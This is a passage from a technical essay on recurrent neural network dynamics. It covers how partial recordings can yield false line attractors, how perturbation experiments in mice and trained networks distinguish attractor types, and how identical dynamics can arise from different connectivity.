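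Recording more units corrects the underestimate for the line attractor, but not necessarily the overestimate for the chain. Qian and colleagues proved that if one records a fixed number of units at the end of a chain, then as the chain grows without limit, the fitted network approaches a short chain whose first unit excites itself with weight 1. One eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach 0, as in a line attractor. The first recorded unit gets its input from an unrecorded neighbour, whose activity closely resembles its own, and the fit attributes the neighbour's influence to the unit itself.

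For normal circuits, they proved that no fitted eigenvalue has a real part larger than the largest in the circuit, so the fit cannot make the circuit's memory look longer than it is. A fit to a symmetric line attractor also preserves the gap between slow and fast modes. When 25 of the 500 units in the symmetric example are recorded, their bound guarantees that one fitted eigenvalue is at least about 0.97 and that no other is above 0.2.

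A chain of only two patterns can also produce a false attractor if the connection between them is strong. In another set of circuits, Qian and colleagues used weights of the form $B = MN^{\mathsf T}$, where $M$ and $N$ each contain $r$ patterns and the two sets are perpendicular. Activity in the patterns of $N$ excites the patterns of $M$, which excite nothing, so the circuit amounts to $r$ chains of two patterns each. All its eigenvalues are again zero, but if the connections are strong, the fitted network has $r$ eigenvalues close to 1. In simulations with finite recordings of 5 per cent of the units, circuits of rank 2 gave a false line attractor and circuits of rank 3 gave a false plane attractor, even though the fits reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly.

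### False fixed points and oscillations

In a linear network, an eigenvalue above 1 would make the activity grow without limit, so the fits never contained one. Tanh units keep activity bounded because their output cannot exceed 1. An eigenvalue above 1 then makes the silent state unstable, and the activity moves away from it. When Qian and colleagues recorded small fractions of nonlinear low-rank circuits, the fitted networks had eigenvalues above 1 that the circuits lacked. Some had extra stable fixed points, and others settled into stable oscillations. A fixed-point search could correctly identify the fixed points of such a network even if the recorded circuit doesn't have them.

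Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods, including ordinary gradient descent and the FORCE rule that Sussillo and Barak used for their flip-flop, and all four produced attractors that did not match the circuit's. In a test with 10 per cent of the units recorded, adding 200 hidden units to stand in for the unrecorded neurons did not fix the mismatch. A longer recording does not fix it either, because the exact results already assume unlimited data.

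The mismatch shrinks as the experimenter records more of the circuit, and it is much less of a danger when the circuit's connectivity is normal. For the chain, the number of recorded units has to be large relative to the chain's length. With 25 units recorded, the two slowest fitted time constants separated sharply only once the chain passed a certain size. These conditions are of limited practical use because recordings cover a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits, and nobody can tell from the fit whether a circuit's connectivity is normal.

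*CORNN* (2023), which introduced one of the four methods, reports a better result from a test in which the known network was only partly observed and followed different equations from the fitted one. The fit recovered the connections poorly but still reproduced the recorded units' activity in a new trial with a perturbation. Qian and colleagues applied the same method to a non-normal low-rank circuit, with 5 per cent of the units recorded, and obtained an oscillation that the circuit does not have. Success on one simulated circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

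Hidden units can also help when the aim is to recover connections. *Fitting summary statistics of neural data with a differentiable spiking network simulator* (2021) describes a test on a simulated network of 500 spiking neurons, of which 69 were visible. A model that included the hidden neurons and constrained their average firing rates recovered the connections more accurately ($R^2 = 0.55$) than one that left them out. When the fit also had to match further statistics of the visible neurons, the $R^2$ for their noise correlations rose from 0.49 to 0.97, but the $R^2$ for the connections rose only to 0.63.

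### Recovery tests that only look for true attractors

Developers of fitting methods commonly validate them by recovering the dynamics of a simulated network. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, for example, a network fitted to the activity of a second network with an approximate ring attractor recovered the ring. This test shows that the method can find an attractor that exists, but not how often it finds one that doesn't, because a method that turned every slow signal into an attractor would also pass. A good control would be to fit a simulated network whose slow signals come from a feedforward chain of unrecorded neurons instead of an attractor.

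Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of *JEDI*, a method that fits many trials at once. It gives each trial a short vector, which a second network converts into the recurrent weights for that trial. They fitted it to 2,880 trials simulated by a network with known fixed points performing MemoryPro, the task of holding an angle over a delay. The test followed the protocol of *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated datasets with known dynamics. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.94, and the fitted network's fixed points closely resembled the original ones, with a central point and an approximate ring of points for the different angles.

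The resemblance to a ring attractor may be less informative than it looks, because the weights can differ between trials. In a ring attractor, all the points exist under one update rule, and the state's position on the ring stores the angle. JEDI's trial vectors are arranged by angle, so the weights may vary with the angle too. The ring could then consist of points from many networks, each with a fixed point only for its own angle. One could check this by running the network with one trial's weights, starting from the fixed points of other trials, and seeing whether it stays there.

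Another test by Jamkhandi and colleagues shows how an unknown input can affect the fitted weights. They drove a simulated network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz. As the frequency rose, the eigenvalues of JEDI's fitted weights spread further along the imaginary axis, which corresponds to faster rotation. JEDI's equations have no term for an external input, so the recurrent weights have to produce the oscillation. They present the wider spread as recovery of the network's spectral properties, but it reflects the frequency of the input and need not correspond to any change in the simulated network's own weights.

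When Jamkhandi and colleagues applied JEDI to a monkey's motor cortex, the fitted networks had stable fixed points that clustered by reach direction, and the neural trajectories ended at them. But the motor cortex receives input from other regions during a reach, and that input can determine where a trajectory ends even if the motor cortex has no fixed point there. Jamkhandi and colleagues acknowledge that recording only some of the neurons may produce a mismatch between the fitted and the real mechanism.

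### Knowing which connections exist

Additional information about the circuit can help. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested this in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, using a simulated larval zebrafish that turns and swims in response to moving stripes. The part of its circuit that processes motion has 36 units, and they tried to recover that part from the activity of all 36. A language model wrote and revised code for candidate models, and a search procedure kept those that best predicted the activity.

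Without the sensory input, even the correct circuit predicted badly, because its activity decays to rest when nothing drives it. The real activity continued because the fish kept seeing stripes, so a baseline that predicted no change did better. Comparing models by their predictions would therefore have favoured a model with false persistence over the correct one, for the same reason that an unrecorded input can look like an attractor.

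Supplying the sensory input was necessary but not sufficient. The best unconstrained model predicted the activity under familiar stimuli with almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods, but it failed on a new combination of stripes because it had learned the wrong connections. In the real circuit, the neurons of the late pretectum receive their input from an earlier group and do not connect to each other. In the fitted model's Jacobian, those incoming connections were largely missing and the late pretectum instead had strong recurrent connections, so the model relied on the group's past activity instead of on sensory input. This happened even though every unit was recorded, so partial observation is not the only source of false recurrence.

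Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with a map of which connections exist, but not their strengths or signs. The best model recovered which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory, along with their relative strengths. Its error in connectivity was less than a thirtieth of the unconstrained model's. When pushed to a saturated state, it also returned to rest much as the real circuit does, whereas the unconstrained model produced false oscillations.

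The study discovered the signs and strengths of the connections, but not the absence of false recurrence in the late pretectum, because the map already showed that this region has no internal connections. The study leaves partial observation to future work, and a map may help less with a hidden chain. The four-unit example whose activity passes through perpendicular patterns has all sixteen possible connections, so a map of existing connections would exclude none of them.

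### What full access to an artificial network solves

Researchers who have an artificial network's weights can see every unit and connection, so partial observation is not a problem for them. They can distinguish the two 500-unit integrators by their eigenvalues alone. This objection therefore does not apply to the analyses of trained networks in the earlier sections, as long as they use the network's own update rule. Partial observation becomes a problem again if an analyst instead fits a small model to a few principal components of a network's activity.

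Even with full access to the network, finding its fixed points may not be sufficient. A search of the chain correctly finds only one fixed point, the silent state, but this doesn't explain how the chain remembers. Explaining that requires looking at how activity passes between patterns. Goldman recommended using the Schur decomposition, which rewrites the weights as perpendicular patterns that each excite themselves and later patterns in a sequence.

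Eigenvalues can mislead even when the weights are known exactly. Qian and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of a chain are extremely sensitive to small changes in its connections. In a 500-unit chain that updates in steps, like the four-unit one, adding a connection of strength 0.0001 from the last unit back to the first gives all 500 eigenvalues a magnitude of about 0.98. This suggests a memory that fades with a time constant of 54 steps, but when the network is run, the output after a pulse stays at 1 for 500 steps and then drops to 0.0001.

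The weights alone also don't show which of several slow or chain-like patterns the output depends on during the task. Finding out usually requires intervening on the network's state. Qian and colleagues regard the same kind of test, directly perturbing neural activity, as the obvious way to check a proposed attractor in the brain.

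## Telling a line attractor from other dynamics by perturbation

An experimenter who cannot read a circuit's weights can still push its state and observe the response. Unlike a fit to ordinary recordings, this shows how the circuit behaves in states its usual inputs did not produce. If the circuit has a line attractor, the effect of a push along the line should last, and the effect of a push off the line should fade. Other dynamics can produce some of the same responses, so whether the experiment can distinguish them from a line attractor depends partly on which pushes the experimenter tries.

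### Three models of a decision

Suppose that activity in a brain area drifts gradually to one of two levels while an animal weighs evidence for two options. Let $s$ be the position on the axis that separates the options, and let $u$ be the input. At least three models could account for the drift:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{point attractor:} \quad & \dot{s} = -0.5\,s + u \\
\text{line attractor:} \quad & \dot{s} = u \\
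\text{two wells:} \quad & \dot{s} = 2s - 0.6\,s^3 + u
\end{aligned}$$

In all three, a displacement $m$ across the axis decays according to $\dot{m} = -m$. (The numbers follow simulations by Tolle and colleagues, simplified by leaving out small constants and lining up the axes.)

The point attractor is leaky, like network B in the first section, and the line attractor accumulates its input, like network A. The third model has two stable points, or wells, at about ±1.83 and an unstable point at 0. Once the evidence has pushed the state to one side of 0, the circuit's own dynamics carry it to the well on that side.

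With suitable inputs, all three models can follow the same path. In the two-well model, the state passes $s = 1$ at a speed of 1.4 with no input. The line attractor has the same speed there with an input of 1.4, and the point attractor with an input of 1.9, of which 0.5 offsets the leak.

Their responses to a small push differ. The table gives the share of the push that remains after one unit of time, compared with the path the state would otherwise have taken:

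| Model | Push along the axis | Push across the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Point attractor | 61% | 37% |
| Line attractor | 100% | 37% |
| Two wells, near the unstable point | about 740% | 37% |
| Two wells, near either well | about 2% | 37% |

Perturbations perpendicular to the axis cannot distinguish these models, because the state returns equally fast in all of them. They are useful as a control, since they show whether a perturbation would have lasted regardless of its direction.

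A single push along the axis is also not enough to identify a line attractor. In the two-well model, the displacement grows near 0 and shrinks near the wells, but at about $s = 1.05$ it momentarily does neither, so a brief test there would suggest a line attractor. Pushes of different sizes help avoid this mistake. From the right-hand well, the state returns after a push of −1.5, which leaves it on the same side, but moves to the other well after a push of −2.5. In a line attractor, both displacements would persist at full size.

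### Trial-to-trial variation as a natural push

Neural activity varies from trial to trial even without stimulation. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, treat this variation as small, naturally occurring perturbations. They average the activity over all trials of the same condition, subtract this average from each trial, and study how the remainder, called the residual, evolves over time.

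If the input adds to the state, so that $x(t+1) = F(x(t)) + u(t)$, and is the same on every trial of a condition, it disappears in the subtraction. For a small residual $\delta$, this leaves

$$\delta(t+1) \approx J(t)\,\delta(t) + \text{noise}$$

where $J(t)$ is the Jacobian of $F$ on the average path. One can therefore estimate the Jacobian without knowing the input.

Galgali and colleagues first simulated a point attractor, a line attractor and a saddle, which represents the unstable point between the wells. With strong input, the combined effect of input and recurrent dynamics was almost the same in all three. The average cosine similarity between the resulting directions of motion was between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. The residuals moved in less similar directions, with average similarities of 0.58 between the line and point attractors, 0.27 between the saddle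 and the line attractor, and 0.02 between the saddle and the point attractor.

They then applied the method to prefrontal recordings from two macaques that judged the direction of moving dots and reported it with an eye movement. They pooled 164 sessions from one monkey and 80 from the other, and fitted the residuals in eight dimensions. The dynamics changed during a trial but were stable throughout, so no pattern of residuals grew. This counts against a saddle in the recorded area, because residuals near a saddle should grow while the monkey is still deciding.

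During the eye movement, the average activity rotated strongly but the residuals did not. If the circuit itself produced the rotation, the residuals should have rotated too. Galgali and colleagues therefore suggest that input from other areas drives the rotation.

The method has a weakness that matters for line attractors. It assumes that any variation in the input from trial to trial is unrelated from one moment to the next. Suppose instead that an upstream area retains a share $\lambda_1$ of its own fluctuations at each step and passes them to the recorded area, which retains a share $\lambda_2$. Regressing each residual on the one before then gives

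$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{1 + \lambda_1\lambda_2}$$

With $\lambda_1 = 0.9$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, the estimate is 0.966. The recorded area has a time constant of 1.4 steps and the upstream area one of 9.5 steps, but the time constant estimated from the residuals is about 28 steps. Swapping the two areas gives the same estimate, so the estimate can't be used to tell which area has the memory. Galgali and colleagues found the same inflation and ambiguity in simulations of two connected areas.

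This inflation makes dynamics look less stable than they are, which strengthens the evidence against a saddle. But it also means that the residuals cannot be used to distinguish a line attractor from a leaky area with slowly varying input. Nor can they be used to locate fixed points, because subtracting the average removes any steady drift along with the input.

### Stimulating selected cells in the hypothalamus

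Stimulation avoids the problem of correlated input because the experimenter chooses when to perturb the network. The most direct test so far of a line attractor in a mammal involves aggression in mice, which can build up during an encounter and outlast the event that provoked it.

In 2023, Nair and colleagues recorded neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice during social encounters and fitted the activity with a switching linear model. One dimension of the model had a time constant of more than 50 seconds. The state moved along this dimension as encounters escalated, and mice with longer time constants were more aggressive. In *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) generalise from such results and suggest that approximate line attractors may encode the intensity and duration of an internal state.

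*The neural computation of internal affective states* (Nair, 2025) proposes that the brain reuses this motif for several internal states. Repeated findings of this kind are weaker evidence than they seem if the fitting method tends to produce slow modes from partial recordings, as the previous section described. But the 2023 study found no line attractor in the medial preoptic area during mating, so the method does not find one everywhere.

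Vinograd, Nair and colleagues tested the proposal in 2024 by stimulating neurons. They needed to keep the mice still under a microscope, and found that the same neurons showed line-attractor dynamics in head-fixed mice watching other mice fight. They used a fitted model to identify the cells that contributed most to the slow dimension, then activated small groups of chosen cells with light while imaging the surrounding activity.

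Stimulating cells that contributed to the line produced activity that persisted after each pulse, and successive pulses moved the state further along the line. Stimulating cells that contributed to a different dimension pushed the state off the line, but it soon relaxed back. This off-line control shows that activity in this region does not simply persist after any stimulation.

Together, these results rule out a fast point attractor whose apparent memory comes from continuing social input, because the input came from the experimenters' pulses, which had ended. They also make a two-well circuit unlikely, since it would settle at one of two levels, whereas several pulses produced a series of levels. A row of many closely spaced stable points would still fit the results, but as Ságodi and colleagues argue, a real line attractor may well be such a row.

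A chain of activity patterns is harder to rule out because it can pass both tests. If each pulse enters at the start of a long chain, its effect lasts until the activity reaches the end, later pulses add to earlier ones, and activity outside the chain fades quickly. Unlike in a line attractor, the pattern of activity keeps changing while the total stays the same, and a push to a late pattern disappears sooner than a push to an early one. One could therefore stimulate several groups of cells that contribute to the line and compare how long the effects last.

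Another objection is that the chosen cells might remain active on their own. The experimenters selected them because they contributed to a slow dimension, which would favour cells with slow internal processes. Vinograd and colleagues also stimulated single cells, and the activity spread selectively to other cells that contributed to the line. Line attractors were more stable in animals where these cells influenced one another more strongly. This supports feedback among the cells, though the correlation does not show that the feedback causes the persistence.

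Their network models matched the data best when they combined dense connections with slow signalling between neurons. With slower signals, the feedback can be less precise. If a unit's signals decay with time constant $\tau$ and it excites itself with weight $w$, its memory lasts $\tau/(1-w)$. For a memory of 100 seconds, signals that last a tenth of a second need $w = 0.999$, while signals that last 10 seconds need only $w = 0.9$. Both circuits would have the same slow mode and would respond in the same way to pushes along it. The stimulation experiment therefore supports the line attractor as a description of the dynamics but does not show how much of the memory comes from the connections and how much from slow signalling.

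### What perturbations can identify in principle

Stimulation experiments test a line that an analyst has already proposed. Tolle and colleagues ask when a model fitted to stimulated activity must have the right dynamics. Their model has a few hidden variables $x$, which the experimenter observes only through their effect on the recorded signals, and which follow

$$x(t+1) = \text{mask} \odot g(x(t)) + B\,u(t) + \text{noise}$$

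Here $u$ is the stimulation and $B$ determines which hidden variables it reaches. The mask is 0 for a variable while stimulation reaches it and 1 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Stimulation therefore replaces a variable's value instead of adding to it, which Tolle and colleagues call a hard intervention.

They prove that, under certain conditions, any two models of this type that predict the same data can differ only in the order, units and zero points of their hidden variables. These differences are harmless, like those between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

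The proof first removes the measurement noise and then shows that the hidden variables of the two models must be related by $\hat{x} = Mx + c$ for some invertible matrix $M$. Interventions restrict $M$ further. Let $D$ and $\hat{D}$ be diagonal matrices with the two models' masks on their diagonals. For both models to predict the same response, they must satisfy

$$MD = \hat{D}M$$

With two variables, of which the stimulation reaches only the first in each model, this becomes

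$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & M_{12} \\ 0 & M_{22} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ M_{21} & M_{22} \end{pmatrix}$$

so $M_{12}$ and $M_{21}$ are zero and the models cannot mix the two variables. With more variables, the argument works if, for every pair, some intervention reaches one variable of the pair and not the other.

The theorem also requires that the recorded signals, apart from noise, determine the hidden state uniquely at each moment. The noise in the dynamics must be Gaussian, with constant variance, and independent of the current state. Every hidden state must be reachable, and the Jacobian of $g$ must be invertible for at least one state. A few neurons recorded from the middle of a long chain would not determine the hidden state uniquely, so the theorem does not rule out false attractors from partial recordings.

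If the states of two models are related by $\hat{x} = Mx + c$, as in the step before the interventions, their Jacobians are $J$ and $MJM^{-1}$, which have the same eigenvalues. If one model has a line of fixed points or two wells, then so does the other. In theory, unlimited recordings without stimulation would therefore be enough to distinguish the three models in the dispute over decisions, provided the conditions hold. Interventions are needed to separate the individual variables.

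Recordings are finite, and a model can learn the dynamics only where the state has been. Without perturbation, a two-well system may stay in one well for a long time. In one of Tolle and colleagues' simulations, even a flexible model failed to learn the transitions between the wells from unstimulated activity. Perturbations help by moving the state into regions it would otherwise rarely visit.

Tolle and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. One is missing perturbations, which leave several models equally compatible with the data. The other is a class of models too narrow to include the correct one, which even perfect data cannot fix.

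They demonstrated the second error with the three decision models. Each simulated system had two hidden variables and ten recorded signals, and received about 600 pulses of varied size over 40 trials. A linear model recovered the point attractor and the line attractor, but it learned a single fixed point from the two-well system. An analyst who compared only linear models might therefore have reported a point attractor with some confidence. A nonlinear model recovered all three systems. The flow patterns they show come from the best of ten training runs, chosen by comparison with the true Jacobians, which would not be available for a real brain. Over all runs, though, the nonlinear model still predicted the hidden states of the two-well system significantly better than the linear model did ($p = 0.0044$).

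Telling these systems apart is easier in simulation than in the brain. The simulated systems received no input except the pulses, and the theorem also assumes that the experimenter knows all the input apart from noise. In the brain, the evidence itself is an unknown input that changes over time.

The simulations do help with designing experiments. In the two-well system, accuracy on the hidden states rose from near chance without pulses to near its maximum with about 600. The low score without pulses may come partly from mixed-up variables, which only interventions can separate. With the number of pulses held constant, varying their size helped considerably, and varying their timing helped less. Pulses of one size at regular intervals worked worst. This makes sense for hard interventions, because a pulse of fixed size always sets the stimulated variable to about the same value.

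The models reconstructed the recorded signals almost perfectly even when their hidden states were wrong. A better test of the hidden states was how well a model could predict everything that followed from the starting state alone.

Tolle and colleagues applied this measure to recordings from a macaque's prefrontal cortex and from one epilepsy patient. In the macaque, the nonlinear model's advantage in such predictions was largest on trials with electrical stimulation. In the patient, they withheld one stimulation site from training, and predictions for that site correlated with the real responses at 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. The site had only ten trials and was 3.5 millimetres from the nearest trained site. The results suggest that linear models are too narrow for these recordings, but do not show which attractors the circuits contain. Electrical pulses may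 also add to ongoing activity without replacing it, so it is unclear how closely they approximate hard interventions.

### Pushing an artificial network

In an artificial network, an analyst can set any state exactly and repeat the same trial with and without a perturbation, keeping every input the same, so an analyst who omits perturbations does so by choice. The analyst still risks using too narrow a class of models, because a linearisation is itself a linear model. In the two-well system, the linearisation has eigenvalue 2 at the unstable point and −4 at either well. An analyst who linearises at only one of these points will miss the others.

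Testing whether a network stores a value on a line attractor requires pushing its state along the line in both directions, from several positions, by several amounts, and at different times in the trial. Each displacement should last as long as the task requires and change the final output by the matching amount. In the four-unit chain of the previous section, adding 1 to the first unit raises the output for four steps, while adding 1 to the last unit raises it for only one. On a line attractor, the effect would last equally long in both cases.

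A small push $\delta$ off the line should leave a lasting displacement of $\ell \cdot \delta$, where $\ell$ is the selection vector, scaled as before. The control should be a push perpendicular to the selection vector rather than to the line. In the two-unit network of the first section, the push $(0, 1)$ is perpendicular to the line but has a lasting effect, while $(1, -1)$ is not perpendicular to it and has none. The same applies to stimulation in animals, where activity can return to the line without returning to the same place on it.

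The result can also depend on which input is on during the test. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* examines a 100-unit network trained on the context-dependent decision task. With the evidence off, the supposed line attractor is a curve along which the state slowly approaches a single stable point. With constant evidence, the network has two stable points and an unstable one between them. A one-variable model reproduces the network's motion in that condition with an error of about 3 per cent.

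Each of the three decision models therefore describes some aspect of this network. With the evidence off, a push along the curve would decay slowly, so the network would look like a line attractor over a short time and a point attractor over a long time. With the evidence on, the state would end up in one of two wells. In the usual version of the task, the evidence fluctuates at every step, and constant evidence represents its average. Finding out which description matters for the behaviour would require pushing the state while the network receives the fluctuating evidence from real trials.

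Because an experimenter can set the network to any state, a perturbation may put it in one it never visits in normal use. If activity has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a push of 0.5 is an ordinary fluctuation in the first direction but fifty standard deviations in the second. It is better to scale each push to the range the network covers in that direction than to perturb only high-variance directions, because the displacement that "not" causes in the sentiment networks has low variance and still changes the answer.

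A push can also reveal a line attractor that the network has but doesn't use. For example, a network could remember its input with a chain of units and contain one more unit, which excites itself with weight 1, connects to the output and receives no input. This unit stays at zero throughout the task. If an analyst sets it to 1, it keeps that value indefinitely and shifts the output, as a line attractor should. The analyst could wrongly conclude that the network uses this attractor for the task, but holding the unit at zero would leave performance unchanged. Analysts therefore need to combine pushes with removal tests like the one on the modifier subspace of the sentiment networks.

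Replacing only the state's position along the line with the position from another trial at the same step keeps the perturbed state closer to normal states. If the line stores the evidence so far, the output should then reflect the other trial's evidence up to that step and the present trial's evidence after it. The network may still never visit the combined state, so it can help to measure its distance from the nearest visited state and repeat the test with more similar pairs of trials. A failure far outside the visited range does not count against the claim, because a line attractor made of tanh units has ends, and a push past an end will not last.

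## From the dynamics to the weights

Even if a network passes every perturbation test for a line attractor, we may not know how its units hold the stored value in place. This matters when someone removes a unit, edits a connection or trains the network on something new. An account of the dynamics that leaves out the units and weights can be complete for some purposes, but perhaps not for these.

### One memory, three circuits

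The first section mentioned that two units can store a value in their sum by exciting each other, or in their difference by inhibiting each other. Three linear networks make the comparison exact. Each follows $h(t+1) = W h(t) + b\,x(t)$ and has the output $c \cdot h(t)$:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

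All three matrices have eigenvalues 1 and 0, so each network has a line attractor, and displacements off the line vanish in one step. In the first network, unit 1 alone stores the value, by exciting itself. In the second, the two units excite each other, and in the third they inhibit each other. If the input weights $b$ and the readout weights $c$ are both $(1, 0)$ in the first network, $(0.71, 0.71)$ in the second and $(0.71, -0.71)$ in the third, the three networks give identical outputs for every input.

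Interfering with unit 2 separates them:

| | Self-excitation | Mutual excitation | Mutual inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after an input pulse of 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Output over the next steps | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output once unit 2 is gone | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Lasting change in unit 1 after adding 1 to unit 2 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

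Deleting unit 2 leaves the first memory intact but makes the other two decay by half at each step. Those two can be distinguished by stimulating unit 2, which raises unit 1's activity in one and lowers it in the other.

The example is a case of a general fact about linear networks. Take any invertible matrix $M$ and describe the state by $Mh$ instead of $h$. A network with the weights

$$W' = M W M^{-1}, \qquad b' = M b, \qquad c' = c\,M^{-1}$$

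has the same eigenvalues as the original. Its output $k$ steps after a pulse is $c' W'^k b' = c\,W^k b$, because every $M$ cancels against an $M^{-1}$. The input-output behaviour is therefore the same too, but the weights can look entirely different. In the example, $M$ is a rotation by 45 degrees in one direction or the other.

Nonlinear networks have less freedom because tanh acts on each unit separately, so mixing the units before applying tanh gives a different result from mixing them afterward. In general, the only exact changes of coordinates between two tanh networks reorder the units or flip their signs. When two tanh networks with very different weights are said to have the same dynamics, they usually share only the layout of their fixed points or the motion along their usual trajectories.

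A change of coordinates preserves the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors' entries for individual units. In a linear network with a full set of eigenvectors, those entries and the eigenvalues together determine the weights, since $W = R\Lambda L$. An analyst loses the information about the circuit only by reporting the eigenvalues and a plot of the main directions of activity without each unit's contribution to each mode.

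### A switching network with one fixed point

In some networks the fixed points explain so little that the analyst has to look at the units. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch at random between a few hidden states and have different output probabilities in each. The simplest of these hidden Markov models has two hidden states and switches between them with probability 0.05 per step. It produces output 1 on 99 per cent of steps in one state and output 3 equally often in the other.

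The main networks have 150 rectified linear units and 100 input channels, which carry only random noise. Because no single output sequence is correct, the training loss measures the distance between a batch of the network's sequences and a batch from the Markov model.

Without noise, the trained networks settle to a single fixed point from every starting state tested, whichever Markov model they imitate. A designer would probably have used one attractor per hidden state instead, with noise pushing the network from one to another, as in the two-well model of the previous section. With noise, the trained network that imitates the two-state model travels around a closed loop in one direction. It lingers in a slow region where one output dominates, crosses quickly to a second slow region where the other output dominates, and later returns by a different path. The loop grows with the variance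 of the noise.

A list of fixed points would therefore be the same for a model with two hidden states and one with five. Torre and colleagues found that linearising around the fixed point was of limited use, and instead mapped how many steps the network takes from each state to change its preferred output. It takes more than 8 steps in slow regions and fewer than 2 in crossings. "Kick-zones", where a few directions are unstable, lie between the two. In the slow regions, different noise sends the network along different paths, but once it has begun to cross, noise makes little difference.

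Six units stand out in the two-state network. Torre and colleagues call them kick-neurons, and they form two groups of three. While the network is in a slow region, the total input to one of these groups is well below zero, so the group is silent. Near the kick-zone this input stays around zero, so a small fluctuation can switch the units on, and during the crossing it is positive. The members of each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise. Each excites itself, inhibits the other and drives one group of kick-neurons.

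Torre and colleagues tested this circuit by running the network from the same states with the same noise, with and without an intervention. When they silenced the kick-neurons, or cut off the noise to the population that drives them, the network stayed in its slow region for all 60 steps. Doubling either one carried the state past the opposite region. Interfering with units outside the noise-accumulating populations left the switching intact.

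No one could have predicted from the population-level picture which six of the 150 units would stop the switching when silenced. But Torre and colleagues identified the kick-neurons by their activity during crossings, and silencing any group of units active at that time might block a crossing. A stricter control would silence other units with the same timing. Torre and colleagues also report these interventions only for the two-state network, although networks trained on several of the other models have similar patterns of excitation and inhibition.

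It is also unclear how well the loop reproduces the Markov model's timing. The two-state model's chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long it has been there, so its stays vary widely in length, with a mean of 20 steps and a standard deviation of 19.5. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, which suggests more regular stays. Three of their four measures of fit (how often each output occurs, how often the output changes, and which output follows which) could match even if every stay lasted about 20 steps. The fourth compares whole sequences and would be more sensitive to the difference. A histogram of the lengths of stay would show directly how well the timing matches.

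### Weights that display the dynamics

Finding the kick-neurons took a search through the units. In a low-rank network, a few vectors determine both the weights and the dynamics, so the connection between them is much easier to see. With a single pair of vectors $m$ and $n$, an input pattern $I$ and an input signal $u$, the equations for $N$ units are

$$\tau \dot{x} = -x + \frac{1}{N}\, m\,\big(n \cdot \phi(x)\big) + I\,u$$

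where $\phi$ is the tanh function. The recurrent input always points along $m$, so in the absence of noise the activity stays in the plane of $m$ and $I$. Write it as $x = \kappa m + vI$, where $v$ is a smoothed copy of the input signal. The $N$ equations then reduce to one for the recurrent activity:

$$\tau \dot{\kappa} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N} \sum_j n_j\,\phi(\kappa m_j + v I_j)$$

When activity is weak, $\phi(x)$ is close to $x$ and the sum becomes $(n \cdot m)\kappa + (n \cdot I)v$. The network has a line attractor if $n \cdot m = N$. The vector $m$ is the direction of the line, and $n$ is the selection vector, so one can read both from the weights.

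We can also predict the effect of deleting a unit. Suppose a linear discrete-time network has rank-one weights $\lambda\, r\, \ell^{\mathsf T}$, with $\ell \cdot r = 1$. Deleting unit $j$ removes one term from that dot product and changes the eigenvalue from $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1 - \ell_j r_j)$. The three two-unit matrices have rank one, and $\ell_2 r_2$ is 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the decay in the table. If 100 units share a memory equally, deleting one lowers the eigenvalue from 1 to 0.99, and the memory then fades with a time constant of about 100 steps.

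Even here, different weights can produce the same activity. A unit with zero entries in both $m$ and $I$ stays silent, so its outgoing weights have no effect until someone stimulates it. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, remove the part of $n$ that is perpendicular to $m$ and $I$, and call what remains the effective connectivity. This is exact for linear units but approximate for tanh units. For example, with $m = (1, 2)$ and $n = (2, -1)$, $n \cdot m$ is zero but $n \cdot \tanh(m)$ is about 0.56, so $n$ still drives the network despite being perpendicular to $m$.

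Their method, LINT, fits a low-rank network to recorded activity. They first tested it on low-rank networks of 512 units with known weights:

| Task | Fit to activity ($R^2$) | Correlation with true effective weights | Correlation with true weights | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed match-to-sample | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 2 |
| Decision-making | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Working memory | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 2 |
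| Context-dependent decision | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1 |

In three of the tasks, LINT recovered the effective weights almost perfectly but the full weights only loosely. On the delayed match-to-sample task, its fit to the activity was the best of the four, but its match to the effective weights was clearly the worst. A close fit to the activity therefore does not guarantee that the method has found the right connections.

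Valente and colleagues then applied LINT to trained networks with no restriction on rank. For the context-dependent decision task, a rank-one fit reproduced a trained network's activity well, while truncating its weight matrix directly required rank 4 or 5. They grouped the fitted network's units by their weights and found two populations that the context cues affect in opposite ways, by moving them to steeper or flatter parts of the tanh curve. Silencing either population impaired the fitted network in only one context, which was different for each population.

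Each unit of the fitted network corresponds to one unit of the original, so the same units could be silenced in the original, and the result was the same. This is a demanding test because the fit used no data from damaged networks and silencing each population affected a different context. The two populations were not apparent in the original network's weights.

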